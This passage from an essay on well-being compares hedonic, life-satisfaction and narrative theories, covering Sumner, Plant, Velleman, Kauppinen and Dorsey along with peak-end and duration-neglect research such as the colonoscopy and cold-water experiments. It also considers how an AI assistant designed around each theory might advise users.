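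The two effects can cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. A woman with a job is awake for 16 hours, spends 8 of them at work at +1 and the other 8 at +4, and so averages +2.5. If she loses her job, her free time feels worse, at only +2.5, but she has 16 hours of it, so her average is still +2.5. If only her feelings from moment to moment matter, losing her job hasn't made her worse off yet. But she would probably be less satisfied with her life, and she would probably act as if she were worse off, since unemployed people are often desperate to find work.

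A hedonist can reply that people are desperate for a job because they wrongly expect it to make them feel better. That may be true of some, but others, like the van Gogh of legend, may know how their days would feel and still want to support a family or be good at something.

### What people say they want

In a 2012 paper, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues presented people with pairs of options, such as a job with reasonable hours and a better-paid one that left less time for sleep. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers usually agreed. When they didn't, the choice often reflected other things people expected from the options, including a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

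This supports Kahneman's claim that people want more than pleasant feelings. It gives less support to the view that they want satisfaction instead, because some versions of the questions were about life satisfaction, and people sometimes chose against that too.

Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, challenged Kahneman from the audience in 2022. Dolan had asked a few hundred of the school's students to choose between high life satisfaction and being happy day to day. About 60% chose satisfaction and 40% chose happiness. He admitted the sample was in no way representative, but it was enough to show that the preference isn't obvious. He also argued from Kahneman's own findings that if people are bad at predicting how they will feel, their goals may be mistaken, and measuring experience is a way to check whether getting what they want does them any good.

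Kahneman replied that he was talking about the long term. He would take something pleasant today rather than tomorrow, but he did not know what it would mean to maximise experience over decades. His reply concerns how people plan and doesn't account for the 40%.

Sumner's theory accounts for those students better than Kahneman's claim does. A student who thinks a good life is one full of happy days will be satisfied when her days are happy, and on Sumner's view she is entitled to judge her life by that standard. His theory also allows for people pursuing the wrong things. A lawyer who works for ten years to become a partner, and then finds that it means nothing to her, made a mistake by her own later judgement. Dolan's point counts against the theory only when someone reaches her goal, is fully informed and satisfied with it, and is still unhappy. To call that a mistake, Dolan has to assume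 that her happiness matters whether or not she thinks it does.

### Deciding to be satisfied

If a person's life goes as well as she judges it to be going, she can apparently improve it by raising her opinion of it. In the earlier paper, Plant calls this the automaximisation objection and reports that he has decided to judge his own life to be going maximally well, just in case the theory is true. He recommends that his readers do the same. His later paper describes someone who has studied some philosophy and decides one day that this is all that matters in life. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, which he is not. According to the theory, his life goes from the best possible to the worst overnight, although only his opinion has changed.

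When the Happier Lives Institute posted the argument online, one reader asked why Plant assumed that people can choose what they want from their lives as a whole. Most people can't make that choice, and someone who longs for children will not stop because it would improve her life satisfaction score. Requiring the judgement to be sincere would therefore rule out most judgements based on whims.

Plant thinks sincerity creates a new problem. He describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who wishes he could stop believing that his relationships are wrong, but can't. If sincere beliefs have authority, the man's life is going badly because of a conviction he wants to be rid of. If his reflective wishes have authority instead, Plant sees nothing that would constrain them any more than the would-be king's. This conclusion seems hasty, because the man has presumably thought hard about his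 upbringing and found reasons against what it taught him, and the would-be king has not. A defender can give weight to such reasons without dictating what people must conclude.

Another reply draws on Plant's own argument that the life satisfaction theory is a form of desire theory, the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone addicted to a drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain, with a free supply for life. Every morning she strongly wants the drug and gets it. If every satisfied desire counted, addiction would make her life better. Parfit therefore considered counting only what people want for their lives as a whole, since hardly anyone wants a life of addiction. Plant asks how a person could judge her life overall except by comparing it with how she wants it to go.

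If he is right about that, a person's judgement of their life is a report that can be false. A woman who wants to raise a family and write music, and who has done neither, cannot make her life match her wishes by saying that it does. Plant replies that the theory then no longer treats her judgement as what makes her life go well. That is true, but the wishes are still her own, and Sumner's argument gave a person at least as much authority over the standards for her life as over whether her life meets them. This defence does not deal with people who sincerely change their standards to something absurd, such as Plant's example of someone who thinks his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. A defender of the theory has to accept that he is doing well, or else say that some standards are wrong whatever a person thinks of them.

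### Lives that nobody is judging

Plant's other main objection concerns those who cannot judge their lives. In Plant's example, a man sets fire to his dog, Fido, to keep warm. Fido howls in agony but has no view about how his life is going as a whole. If well-being consists in such views, the fire has not made Fido worse off. The same would hold for babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

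Sumner tries to avoid this by saying that any creature capable of pleasure and pain can find its life agreeable or disagreeable. Plant answers that disliking a burn is very different from assessing a life, which seems to require at least a sense of oneself. If recognising oneself in a mirror is a fair test of that, great apes, dolphins and elephants pass, while giant pandas and sea lions have failed. Asking what a dog would think of its life if it could think about it doesn't help much either, because the answer would come from an imaginary, much cleverer dog, and we could ask the same hypothetical question about a mountain.

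A defender could say that pleasure and pain matter for creatures who can't judge their lives, and satisfaction matters for those who can. Plant points out that our ancestors must then have included an ape who could just about judge her life and whose parents, with almost the same mind, could not. It would be strange if well-being were something quite different for her than for her parents. And if pain is bad for a dog that has no opinion about its life, it is hard to see why pain should stop being bad for a person once she has an opinion about hers. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone having bizarre standards.

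### Coins, sunshine and national habits

A life satisfaction score also has to reflect the person's judgement of her life, and psychologists disagree about how well it does. Suikkanen mentions an experiment in which people who had just found a "lost" coin reported being more satisfied with their lives. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and got higher ratings on the sunny ones. Results like these were the basis for the view that such judgements are too unreliable and biased to use, a view Replication Index attributes to Kahneman in 1999. The psychologist Ed Diener continued to treat life satisfaction as one of three important measures, alongside positive and negative feelings.

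Passing circumstances now seem to affect people's answers about life satisfaction less than was once thought. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather, and found little sign that people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. Plant notes that 96 to 99% of people asked about their life satisfaction give an answer, and that people who say they are less satisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them. Both findings would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise.

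Lasting differences in how people answer may be a bigger problem than passing influences such as finding a coin or sunny weather. The French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans or Danes, and Kahneman and Riis suggest that this could be due entirely to how the French judge their lives and talk about them. They cite a study in which Japanese-American students reported lower well-being than white American students when looking back, but the same when reporting their feelings at the time. If people use the scale differently, a change in one user's score from month to month will be easier to interpret than a difference between two users' scores.

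### Advice by the user's own standards

An assistant built on this view would first find out what the user wants from life. If the painter asked whether to retrain as an accountant, it could tell him what accountants earn and how rarely painters in his position go on to sell their work. Under Sumner's information condition, a judgement that depends on ignorance has no authority, so the assistant has a reason to tell him. If he knew this and still preferred to paint, the assistant would help him continue, for example by finding a cheaper studio.

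Unlike hedonism, the view also gives an assistant a reason not to flatter the user who wrote a bad novel that she will never show to anyone. If she wants to have written something good, her satisfaction depends on a false belief about the novel, and on Sumner's theory it does not show that her life is going well.

Dissatisfied users would be a harder test. Suppose a nurse rates her life 4 out of 10 because she had hoped to become a doctor. An assistant could help her apply to medical school or persuade her to stop wanting to go, which would be quicker and might raise her score just as much. Giving up the ambition is sometimes good advice, for instance if she is 60 and has never forgiven herself. Under Sumner's ban on manipulation, the assistant may offer her reasons that she can examine and reject, but it may not wear down her ambitions or recast her past just to raise her rating.

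Some users are like the miserable one of Kahneman's two equally satisfied people. A man who cares for his disabled wife may be exhausted and low most days and still rate his life 8 out of 10, because he is keeping a promise. The assistant would have a reason to suggest a weekend of respite care only if feeling better was part of what he wanted from his life. Suikkanen expects that most people want that, so the assistant would usually suggest respite care. But if the man sincerely thought that his own comfort didn't matter, the theory would give the assistant no reason to make his days easier.

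## The case for the shape and story of a life

In 1982, the philosopher Michael Slote described two politicians who reach the same high office and do equal good there. One reaches it in middle age, after years of being ignored, and is still in power when he dies. The other reaches it young, loses it and never wins it back. Slote thought most people would immediately call the first man more fortunate. Yet the two lives could contain the same number of good and bad years.

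On the narrative view, the order of events in a life and the relations between them affect how good the life is for the person living it. A sum of feelings leaves out both. A person's own opinion of their life may reflect this order and these relations, but it can also be mistaken about them, so the narrative view can conflict with either the experiencing self or the remembering self.

### Two lives with the same sum

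*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares a life that starts in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that starts in bliss and ends in misery. Every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life to be better. His argument needs only the weaker claim that this judgment is reasonable, since it would be plainly mistaken if a life's well-being were the sum of the well-being in its moments.

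*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has five twenty-year periods, with levels of well-being that rise from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another has the same levels in reverse, so both total 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and anyone who judges a life by adding up its moments would have to call it the better one.

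Velleman doubts that people who prefer an improving life are tacitly assuming that the joys of maturity are deeper than those of childhood, as a hedonist may suspect. He thinks that, if asked for their reasons, they would more likely just say that it is better for a life to improve. He also points out an odd consequence of judging a life by adding up its happiness. Every happy year of childhood would raise the lowest total the life could fall to, yet nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and thinks that its subject has already secured fifteen years' worth of a good life.

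Slote's own explanation was that goods count for more when they come late. To test this, Velleman imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, and telling him nothing else. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't much care until he learned that the early success would lead to a collapse, or that the late one would complete a long climb. The same election victory can mean that years of frustration are over or that a fall is about to begin, and Velleman thinks this meaning determines what the victory adds to the politician's life. Later events can change the meaning without changing how well off he was on election night.

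*Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010) gives the vague word "meaning" a more definite sense. One event affects the meaning of another if it limits what people can truthfully say about the other and which emotions are appropriate to it. After a shop goes bankrupt, for instance, nobody can truthfully call its opening the start of a thriving business.

### Misfortunes that lead somewhere

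Velleman's next examples keep the order of good and bad times the same and vary only how they are connected. In one life, someone learns from a personal tragedy. In another, she suffers the same tragedy but learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. At each moment, she is equally well off in both. If only the sum mattered, a person urged to learn from her tragedy could reasonably answer that she would rather read a book. Velleman thinks this answer misses the point of learning from misfortune, because the lesson redeems the tragedy by giving it a place in her progress through life, while the encyclopedia only compensates for it.

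Velleman makes the same point with two marriages. In both lives, lasting contentment follows ten unhappy years. In one, the person divorces and immediately remarries happily. In the other, the original marriage matures, and the bad years turn out to be the foundation of the good ones. Velleman prefers the second life even if every day feels the same as the corresponding day of the first.

Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, argues that growth is what makes such lives attractive, and that redemption has no value of its own. This plausibly explains the appeal of the pauper who becomes a king. It is less convincing for the encyclopedia case, because Velleman stipulates that the reader learns just as much as someone who learns from the tragedy. Dunkle could reply that people who prefer the lesson from the tragedy are imagining a deeper change of character than any book would produce.

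Velleman thinks a person has two sets of interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other. People live through successive moments and can also think about their lives as a whole, and he treats both points of view as their own. He doubts that a gain in one set of interests can always make up for a loss in the other, so some turns in a life might be bad in a way that no amount of extra pleasure could offset.

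### Is the slope itself worth anything?

Dorsey agrees that the shape of a life is significant, but thinks it is only a sign of something else. He compares two weekends. On one, he has a great time watching football on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and has barely recovered by Sunday. On the other, he starts with the hangover and ends with the football. If an upward slope were good in itself, the second weekend would be better, but Dorsey sees no difference worth mentioning. He says the same of two equally successful people, one of whom enjoys a weekly glass of wine a little more each year and the other a little less.

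Dorsey also compares two real sporting careers. The American football player John Riggins had his greatest success at 33, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. McKeon's life may have the better slope, but Dorsey doesn't think that is a reason to prefer it, since each man succeeded at what he set out to do and peaked at an age that suited his project. A rising life is usually one in which long-term projects succeed, and a falling life one in which they fail, but Dorsey thinks the success or failure matters rather than the slope.

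Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to say how much each event contributes. The narrative value of an event $e$ is

$$NV(e) = C \times V \times D,$$

where $C$ is how far the event helps or hinders the person's goals, including goals they adopt later, $V$ is how valuable those goals are, and $D$ is how far the person deserves to succeed because of the abilities they have used. Kauppinen gives no procedure for assigning the numbers and offers the formula as a rough guide.

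Suppose a woman spends a Saturday revising her novel, and the day scores 2 for contribution, 3 for the value of the goal and 3 for desert. Multiplying these gives 18. If a friend had written most of the book, desert might drop to 1 and the total to 6. If the revisions turn out to be useless, the total is 0, however pleasant the Saturday was. A lifetime of success at counting blades of grass scores close to nothing, because the goal has almost no value. Bad luck does more harm to a life story when the person has earned success. In Kauppinen's example, a meteor hits the house of a mathematician who is about to solve a problem. This is worse for her story if she has pushed her mind to its limit than if she has hardly tried.

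Kauppinen adds up the scores, as Bentham's method does. But the formula breaks separability, because Saturday's score depends on what happens to the novel months later. Dorsey also thinks that a moment's value can depend on its relations to other moments, and that the value of a life could still be the sum of those values. The serious disagreement with Kahneman is therefore about what determines a moment's value, rather than whether to add the values up.

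The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested a case to Kauppinen that both of these theories have trouble explaining. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither did anything to bring the change about, but the first life still seems preferable. Kauppinen tentatively answers that a person who identifies with a group shares in the group's story. That would explain the preference if the man followed the gay rights movement closely. It wouldn't explain it if he took no interest in the movement, and his improving life seems preferable even then. Either an upward slope has some value of its own, or people are drawn to it for reasons unconnected with value.

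In *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, Bruckner offers a simpler account, on which a life's shape is good or bad for someone only if they want their life to have that shape or want it not to. Dorsey objects with the case of O. J. Simpson, the football star whose fame ended in a murder trial and later prison. Suppose Simpson minded being in prison but had no preference about his life's shape. Dorsey thinks the downfall itself would still make his life worse. A reader who doesn't share that reaction has little reason to adopt a more complicated account than Bruckner's.

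### A true story and a remembered one

Velleman and Kauppinen both distinguish how good a life is from how good a story it makes, so the narrative view does not automatically favour the remembering self, which is the one that tells stories. Velleman says that the improving life is the story of a better life, which is different from being a better story to tell. Kauppinen argues more explicitly that people can tell many true stories about the same life, and that what is good for someone is that certain relations hold between the events themselves. A life of one success after another might make a dull film, but he thinks that would not make it worse for the person living it.

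The value of a life's story does not depend on anyone remembering it. Kauppinen thinks it is good for a person to have helped someone even if she never finds out. Similarly, if a retired nurse with dementia forgets the clinic she founded, she loses the pleasure of recalling it, but her years of work still produced it.

A person can also remember a better story than the one that happened. Imagine a man who retires and rates his career 9 out of 10. He believes he built his company through talent and hard work, because he has told that story so often. In fact his business partner did most of the work, and he took the credit and forced her out. On the narrative view his rating is too high, because he did little to deserve his success, whatever he believes.

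Sumner's theory would also discount the rating, because it depends on a false belief. But if the man learned the truth and remained just as satisfied, Sumner would have to accept his judgement, while Kauppinen would not. People can also rate their lives too low, as when a teacher dies convinced that she achieved nothing, although several of her pupils owe their careers to her.

Telling stories about oneself can still do some good. The philosopher Connie Rosati, quoted in *A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022), argues that it benefits people by affecting their present condition and what they go on to do. A widower who comes to see his grief as part of a long and happy marriage may find it easier to get up in the morning. Kauppinen accepts this benefit but counts it as a contribution to happiness, separate from the value of what happened.

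### Keeping the sum

Kahneman and Riis reply that the order of events matters but the order of felt utilities does not, since each feeling already reflects what came before it. Their example is winning the lottery. Suppose a win is worth +6 a day for a week to someone who has just escaped from debt, and +2 to someone who won a bigger prize last month. These values already reflect the order of events, so giving the order any further weight would count it twice.

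This deals well with the two politicians, since the one who fell young presumably felt bitter for decades, but less well with the two marriages, where Velleman stipulates that the feelings are the same. Kahneman and Riis can answer that nothing is then left to prefer, or that people can't imagine the feelings being equal. A woman who regards her first ten years of marriage as wasted would surely feel some regret. Velleman answers a similar point about misfortune by arguing that if peace of mind were all that mattered, any other pleasure would do as well, including forgetting the misfortune. People who want to make sense of a tragedy don't usually accept forgetting it as a substitute. The philosopher Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, sides with Kahneman and Riis on this and counts narrative only when it affects experience.

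Hersch and Weltman defend adding up the well-being of moments in a different way, by counting more in the value of each moment. They divide a moment's well-being into the value it has on its own, the value it has in light of the past, and the value of what the person expects or could expect from the future. Their example is Val, who acts in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. The award is worth more to Val because of those years, but the extra value belongs to 2005 and afterwards, and the years of obscurity stay as bad as they were.

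Hersch and Weltman's scheme still treats the value of a life as the sum of the value of its moments, but that value doesn't depend only on what the experiencing self feels. Val's award can gain value from the past even if Val doesn't think about the past or feel anything. A minute-by-minute record of Val's moods would miss this added value. A hedonist can set it to zero, but then the scheme supports narrative no more than Bentham did.

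Hersch and Weltman disagree with Kauppinen about luck. When an athlete trains for years and then loses the championship by a fluke, Kauppinen holds that the loss lowers the value of the training. Hersch and Weltman reply that the training was valuable because it could be expected to help, just as an investment can be good even if bad luck makes it fail. The comparison supports less than they need, because an investor who chose well and lost everything is still poorer. They can say that she becomes poorer only when the investment fails, and that the athlete likewise becomes worse off only when the championship is lost. The dispute is then largely about when the loss of value occurs, and two people who disagree about that might still rank every life in the same order.

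In Dorsey's example, a physicist called Albert dies a year before finishing his life's work, and a student completes it for him. Hersch and Weltman accept that if a freak accident had stopped her, Albert's life would have gone no worse, unless a person can have well-being after death. The more strongly one feels that the accident would have been bad for Albert as well as for physics, the more serious a problem this is for their view.

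### Jen's extra five years

All these arguments rely on people's reactions to imagined lives, and some of those reactions are suspect. In 2001 the psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi published experiments in which people read about an invented woman called Jen. She was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident, at either 30 or 60. In other versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less so than the rest. Readers rated how desirable her life was as a whole and how much total happiness it contained.

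The extra years lowered both ratings. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. When Jen's life was terrible, adding five years that were merely bad made people rate it as more desirable. Doubling the happy life from 30 years to 60 made no difference. Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he urged the team to show both versions to the same people, because he didn't believe anyone comparing them would say that five slightly happy years made a life worse, but most people did.

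The answers about total happiness must be mistaken, whatever theory of a good life is correct, because adding some happiness to a total cannot reduce it. People seem to have rated Jen's typical year instead of her total happiness. The ratings of desirability are harder to call mistaken, since someone could sincerely think a life is better if it ends at its happiest point. But these ratings changed in the same way as the mistaken answers, and few people would tell a happy woman of 30 that five more pleasant years would make her life worse, so a bias is the better explanation of both.

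That weakens the case for the improving life. Anyone who gives too much weight to endings will prefer it to the declining one, even without noticing how its events are connected. The same bias would also explain the appeal of Harman's example. This is less of a problem for Dorsey, because Jen's last five years affect no project of hers, and he already thinks people should ignore slopes of that kind.

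The example of the marriages holds up better. Both lives have the same worst years, the same best years and the same ending, so a reader who looked only at peaks, endings or averages would rate them equal. People who prefer the marriage that matured must be responding to something else. Their preference doesn't prove that this other feature is valuable, and they may be imagining warmer feelings despite the instructions. But cases like this support the narrative view better than cases of rising and falling lives do.

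### People who don't live in stories

In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2004) rejects both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the separate claim that a good life requires them to do so. He describes some people as Diachronic, meaning that they think of the self they now experience as something that was there in the more distant past and will be there in the future (Mackenzie, 2010). Others, whom he calls Episodic, do not. An Episodic woman knows that she went to school in Leeds, but she doesn't feel that the self she is now was there.

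Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson's argument sets a limit on narrative theories of the self without offering a real alternative. But even a few Episodic people are counterexamples to the claim that everyone needs a story to live well.

Kauppinen agrees that people who never think in stories can lead good lives, so Episodic people are not counterexamples to his view. The Episodic woman can still spend ten years restoring a canal and succeed. But it is unclear why the connection between her efforts and the canal should be good for her if she feels no tie to the person who began digging. Velleman thinks a sequence of events can be good only for a creature capable of caring about it, which is why he denies that a cow has a good or bad life as a whole. The Episodic woman could care, so by his test her life as a whole can go well or badly for her. But the fact that she could care is a weak reason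 to tell her that it matters. It seems better to follow Kauppinen's suggestion that the past should count for less in the interests of someone with weaker psychological connections to it.

### Leaving the user something to do

An assistant built on the narrative view would take into account how a user succeeds. If a woman wants to have written a novel and the assistant writes it for her, she gets the book, but she hardly deserves the success more than a farmer in Kauppinen's paper whose rice grows because ducks happen to scatter the seed. The assistant would do better to criticise her chapters and let her rewrite them, even if she would enjoy being given a finished draft more. It could still write her tax letters, because they are not part of anything she hopes to achieve.

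An assistant that serves the story of a life would also have to be truthful about the past. A man who lost his job yesterday may want to hear that losing it changed his life for the better. That isn't true yet, but it could become true if he uses what he learned there in his next job, and the assistant can help him do that.

Decisions about whether to give something up are harder. In Kauppinen's example, Don has been married for twenty years, some of them difficult, and could leave his wife for someone who would make him somewhat happier. Suppose his future is worth 60 if he leaves and 50 if he stays, but staying would make the earlier struggles worth 20 more by making them part of a lasting marriage. Staying is better by 70 to 60 if his whole life counts, but leaving is better if only his future does. The philosopher Ben Bradley doesn't think it imprudent to choose the best available future,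 and economists warn against the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. Kauppinen leaves the weighting partly to Don. An assistant could ask Don how much it matters to him that the marriage lasts, but it should hesitate to raise the point with someone whose marriage is making her miserable, because she may be staying for fear of having wasted the years.

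Strawson gives a reason for similar caution with every user. First Things' *Narrative Selves?* quotes his warning that the demand for a narrative outlook "can be highly destructive in psychotherapeutic contexts". If a user mentions a bad year and doesn't seem to want to connect it with the rest of his life, the assistant can help with whatever is wrong today without asking what the year taught him.

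## Whether memory misjudges experience

A developer who trains an assistant on people's later ratings needs to know whether those ratings are mistaken. If people misremember how an episode felt, anyone who sides with the experiencing self has a factual reason to distrust the ratings, as well as a philosophical one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people reported their feelings during an episode and judged it as a whole afterward.

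### Films, colonoscopies and cold water

In 1993 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman published experiments with 16 short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, including one of an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes, and each viewer saw the long version of half the films and the short version of the others. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated how much pleasure or discomfort the film had given them overall. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of the peak and final readings correlated with the overall rating at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. When the researchers controlled for that average, a film's length had almost no relation to its rating (0.06 and −0.02).

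A viewer asked "How much discomfort did you experience overall?" might reasonably think of the worst moment. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked viewers to help choose unpleasant clips for a videotape that would cause future audiences as little unpleasantness as possible. Two minutes of an amputation should then count as worse than 45 seconds, but the viewers did not take length into account in their rankings.

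Donald Redelmeier, a doctor in Toronto, and Kahneman then studied patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The examinations lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, with an average of 23. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds, and afterwards rated the total amount of pain they had experienced. These final ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with the length of the examination. The doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to its length, with a correlation of 0.05.

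Reporting pain every minute might have drawn the patients' attention to the worst and last moments. For 53 patients, an observer in the room estimated the pain instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates still predicted what the patients said later, with a correlation of 0.71.

In a larger study, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to an extended one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This added about a minute on average and was uncomfortable, but milder than what came before. The patients didn't know which version they were having.

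| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Discomfort as remembered afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who ranked it the worst of eight experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending clearly improved the patients' memories, but its effect on whether they returned for another colonoscopy is much less certain. Over about five years, 53% returned after the extended procedure and 48% after the usual one, a difference small enough to be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings. The odds of returning were then 41% higher after the extended procedure, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 96%. The gain came almost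 entirely from patients who had little other reason to come back, of whom 43% returned after the extended procedure and 32% after the usual one.

The two groups suffered about equally, so the trial does not show that patients who suffered more remembered less. The extra minute can only have added discomfort for any one patient, but the extended group happened to have slightly less pain earlier on. Pain in that group averaged 3.5 over 27.6 minutes, or about 97 points in total, compared with 3.7 over 26.8 minutes, or about 99 points, in the other group. Even patients who could add up their pain perfectly would have had no reason to rate the extended procedure as worse. The ending did have a disproportionate effect on memory, since remembered discomfort was about 10% lower in the extended group while total pain was less than 3% lower.

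In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) ran a cleaner test by putting the same people through both a shorter and a longer episode. In the short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. This was still painful, but less so for most of them. Half the students did the long trial first. The researchers then told the students there would be a third trial and let each choose which of the first two to repeat.

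Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, which nobody who wanted as little pain as possible would have done. As the peak-end rule predicts, the preference appeared among the 21 students whose reported pain fell by at least two points out of 14 in the last half-minute. Of these, 17 chose the long trial. For the other 11, the two trials had about the same peak and the same end, and 5 chose the long one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for reports during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, bringing the total across both experiments to 46 of 69, or two-thirds. People who saw no difference between the trials would have split evenly, so the preference is real, but a large minority didn't share it.

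Practice doesn't seem to correct this misjudgment. In another experiment, people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and then the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to prefer to hear the longer one again, and this preference persisted over ten decisions.

### Whether the choice is a mistake

Kahneman and his co-authors call the students' preference a mistake, because adding pain to an episode can only make it worse and they could find no good reason for choosing the longer trial. Unpublished experiments support them. People who saw a short and a long trial described side by side almost always chose the short one. When people judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. For example, they judged an episode with discomfort ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4, taken every five minutes, to be much less unpleasant than one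 with ratings of 2, 5 and 8, although the longer episode consists of the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort.

The students' other answers also suggest a mistake. On average, they said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest. Both claims are false, since the long trial began with the whole of the short one. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, and Kahneman and colleagues heard one of them mutter, after comparing the durations, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." But the students' choices correlated only weakly with their knowledge of which trial was longer (0.16), and strongly with their comparisons of overall discomfort (0.80).

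The students also seemed to get nothing in return for the extra pain. All of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and nobody described the last half-minute as enjoyable. Relief was stronger after the short trial. The researchers doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to stay in the water, and they saw no sign that the students were deliberately accepting more pain in exchange for a better memory.

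A defender of the remembering self can reply that the students knew what both trials felt like, while people reading a description did not. People usually trust knowledge gained from experience more. *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) cites a later chapter by Kahneman, which reports that participants in the cold-water experiment kept their preference even after the researchers had explained the difference between the trials. Perhaps the preference is like an optical illusion, which persists after someone measures the lines. Or perhaps the students cared about how the experience ended and not only about how much it hurt. But having felt both trials can't change which one contained more pain. Even if the students cared about something else, they were wrong to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort.

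Another reply is that memory serves its purpose when it keeps the worst moment and the outcome. Kahneman and colleagues accept that remembered utility helps an animal decide whether to approach or avoid a situation it has met before. They cite a 1954 experiment in which rats that had received repeated electric shocks were more afraid if the shocks had been stronger, but not if they had lasted longer. An animal that can run away may have more use for knowing how bad a place can get than for knowing how long it once stayed there.

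That may explain why memory ignores length, but it doesn't make the resulting judgements accurate. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast may be well designed, since a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm, but those alarms are still false. Kahneman and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that natural selection favours fitness and need not maximise pleasure or minimise pain.

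Endings can also deserve extra weight because of what they reveal. A man who waits hopefully for an hour at a consulate and is then refused a visa will probably call it a terrible morning, although most of it was pleasant enough. Kahneman and colleagues mention such cases themselves, and suggest that people may not count the pleasure of hoping when what they hoped for doesn't happen. The man came for a visa, so he has good reason to judge the morning by whether he got one. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, make a similar argument about judgements of longer periods. People may learn more about themselves from rare, intense experiences than from ordinary days, and recent experiences show how their lives are developing.

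This defence doesn't apply to the cold-water experiment, where the students learned nothing from the last half-minute and both trials ended with a warm towel. But it does limit what the experiment can show, because the students had no purpose in the water beyond getting through it, so discomfort was almost the only thing they could judge. A user who spends half an hour asking an assistant about a visa application and then says the conversation was good may mean that she now knows which form to send. Her answer would be mistaken only if she had been asked how the half-hour felt.

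### How much peaks and ends add to the average

People could also prefer the long trial because they judge an experience by its average moment, without giving special weight to peaks or ends. Conversation B, which added ten milder minutes to the unpleasant conversation A, has a worse total but a better average (−140 / 30, or about −4.7, compared with −6 for A). Someone who judged by averages would therefore prefer B, as would someone following the peak-end rule. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, describe duration neglect as a sign that people average the parts of an experience when they ought to add them up.

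The largest review of the evidence, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), doesn't separate the two explanations. It combined 174 results and found an average correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgements. The peak and the end predicted those judgements better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did, but only about as well as the plain average of all the moments. The length of an experience had essentially no effect. Duration neglect is therefore better supported than the claim that people judge an episode by its peak and end.

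The colonoscopy trial provides similar evidence. A patient's average pain predicted remembered discomfort better (0.56) than either the peak (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) did alone, though Redelmeier and colleagues don't give a figure for the peak and the end combined. These measures overlap a good deal, because patients with a more painful peak tend to have more pain overall. A study therefore has to account for the average to show that the peak or the end also matters.

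Scharbert and colleagues studied 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, their phones asked them four or five times a day how happy they felt, which produced more than 131,000 reports. At the end, everyone said how happy they were in general. Some also said how happy they had been over the four weeks, and others estimated the average of the answers they had given. The researchers first predicted each judgement from the person's actual average, then added the happiest moment and the last one as predictors.

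| Question | Variation explained by the average | With the peak and end moments added |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 46% | 48% |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 34% | 35% |
| Average of one's own answers | 55% | 55% |

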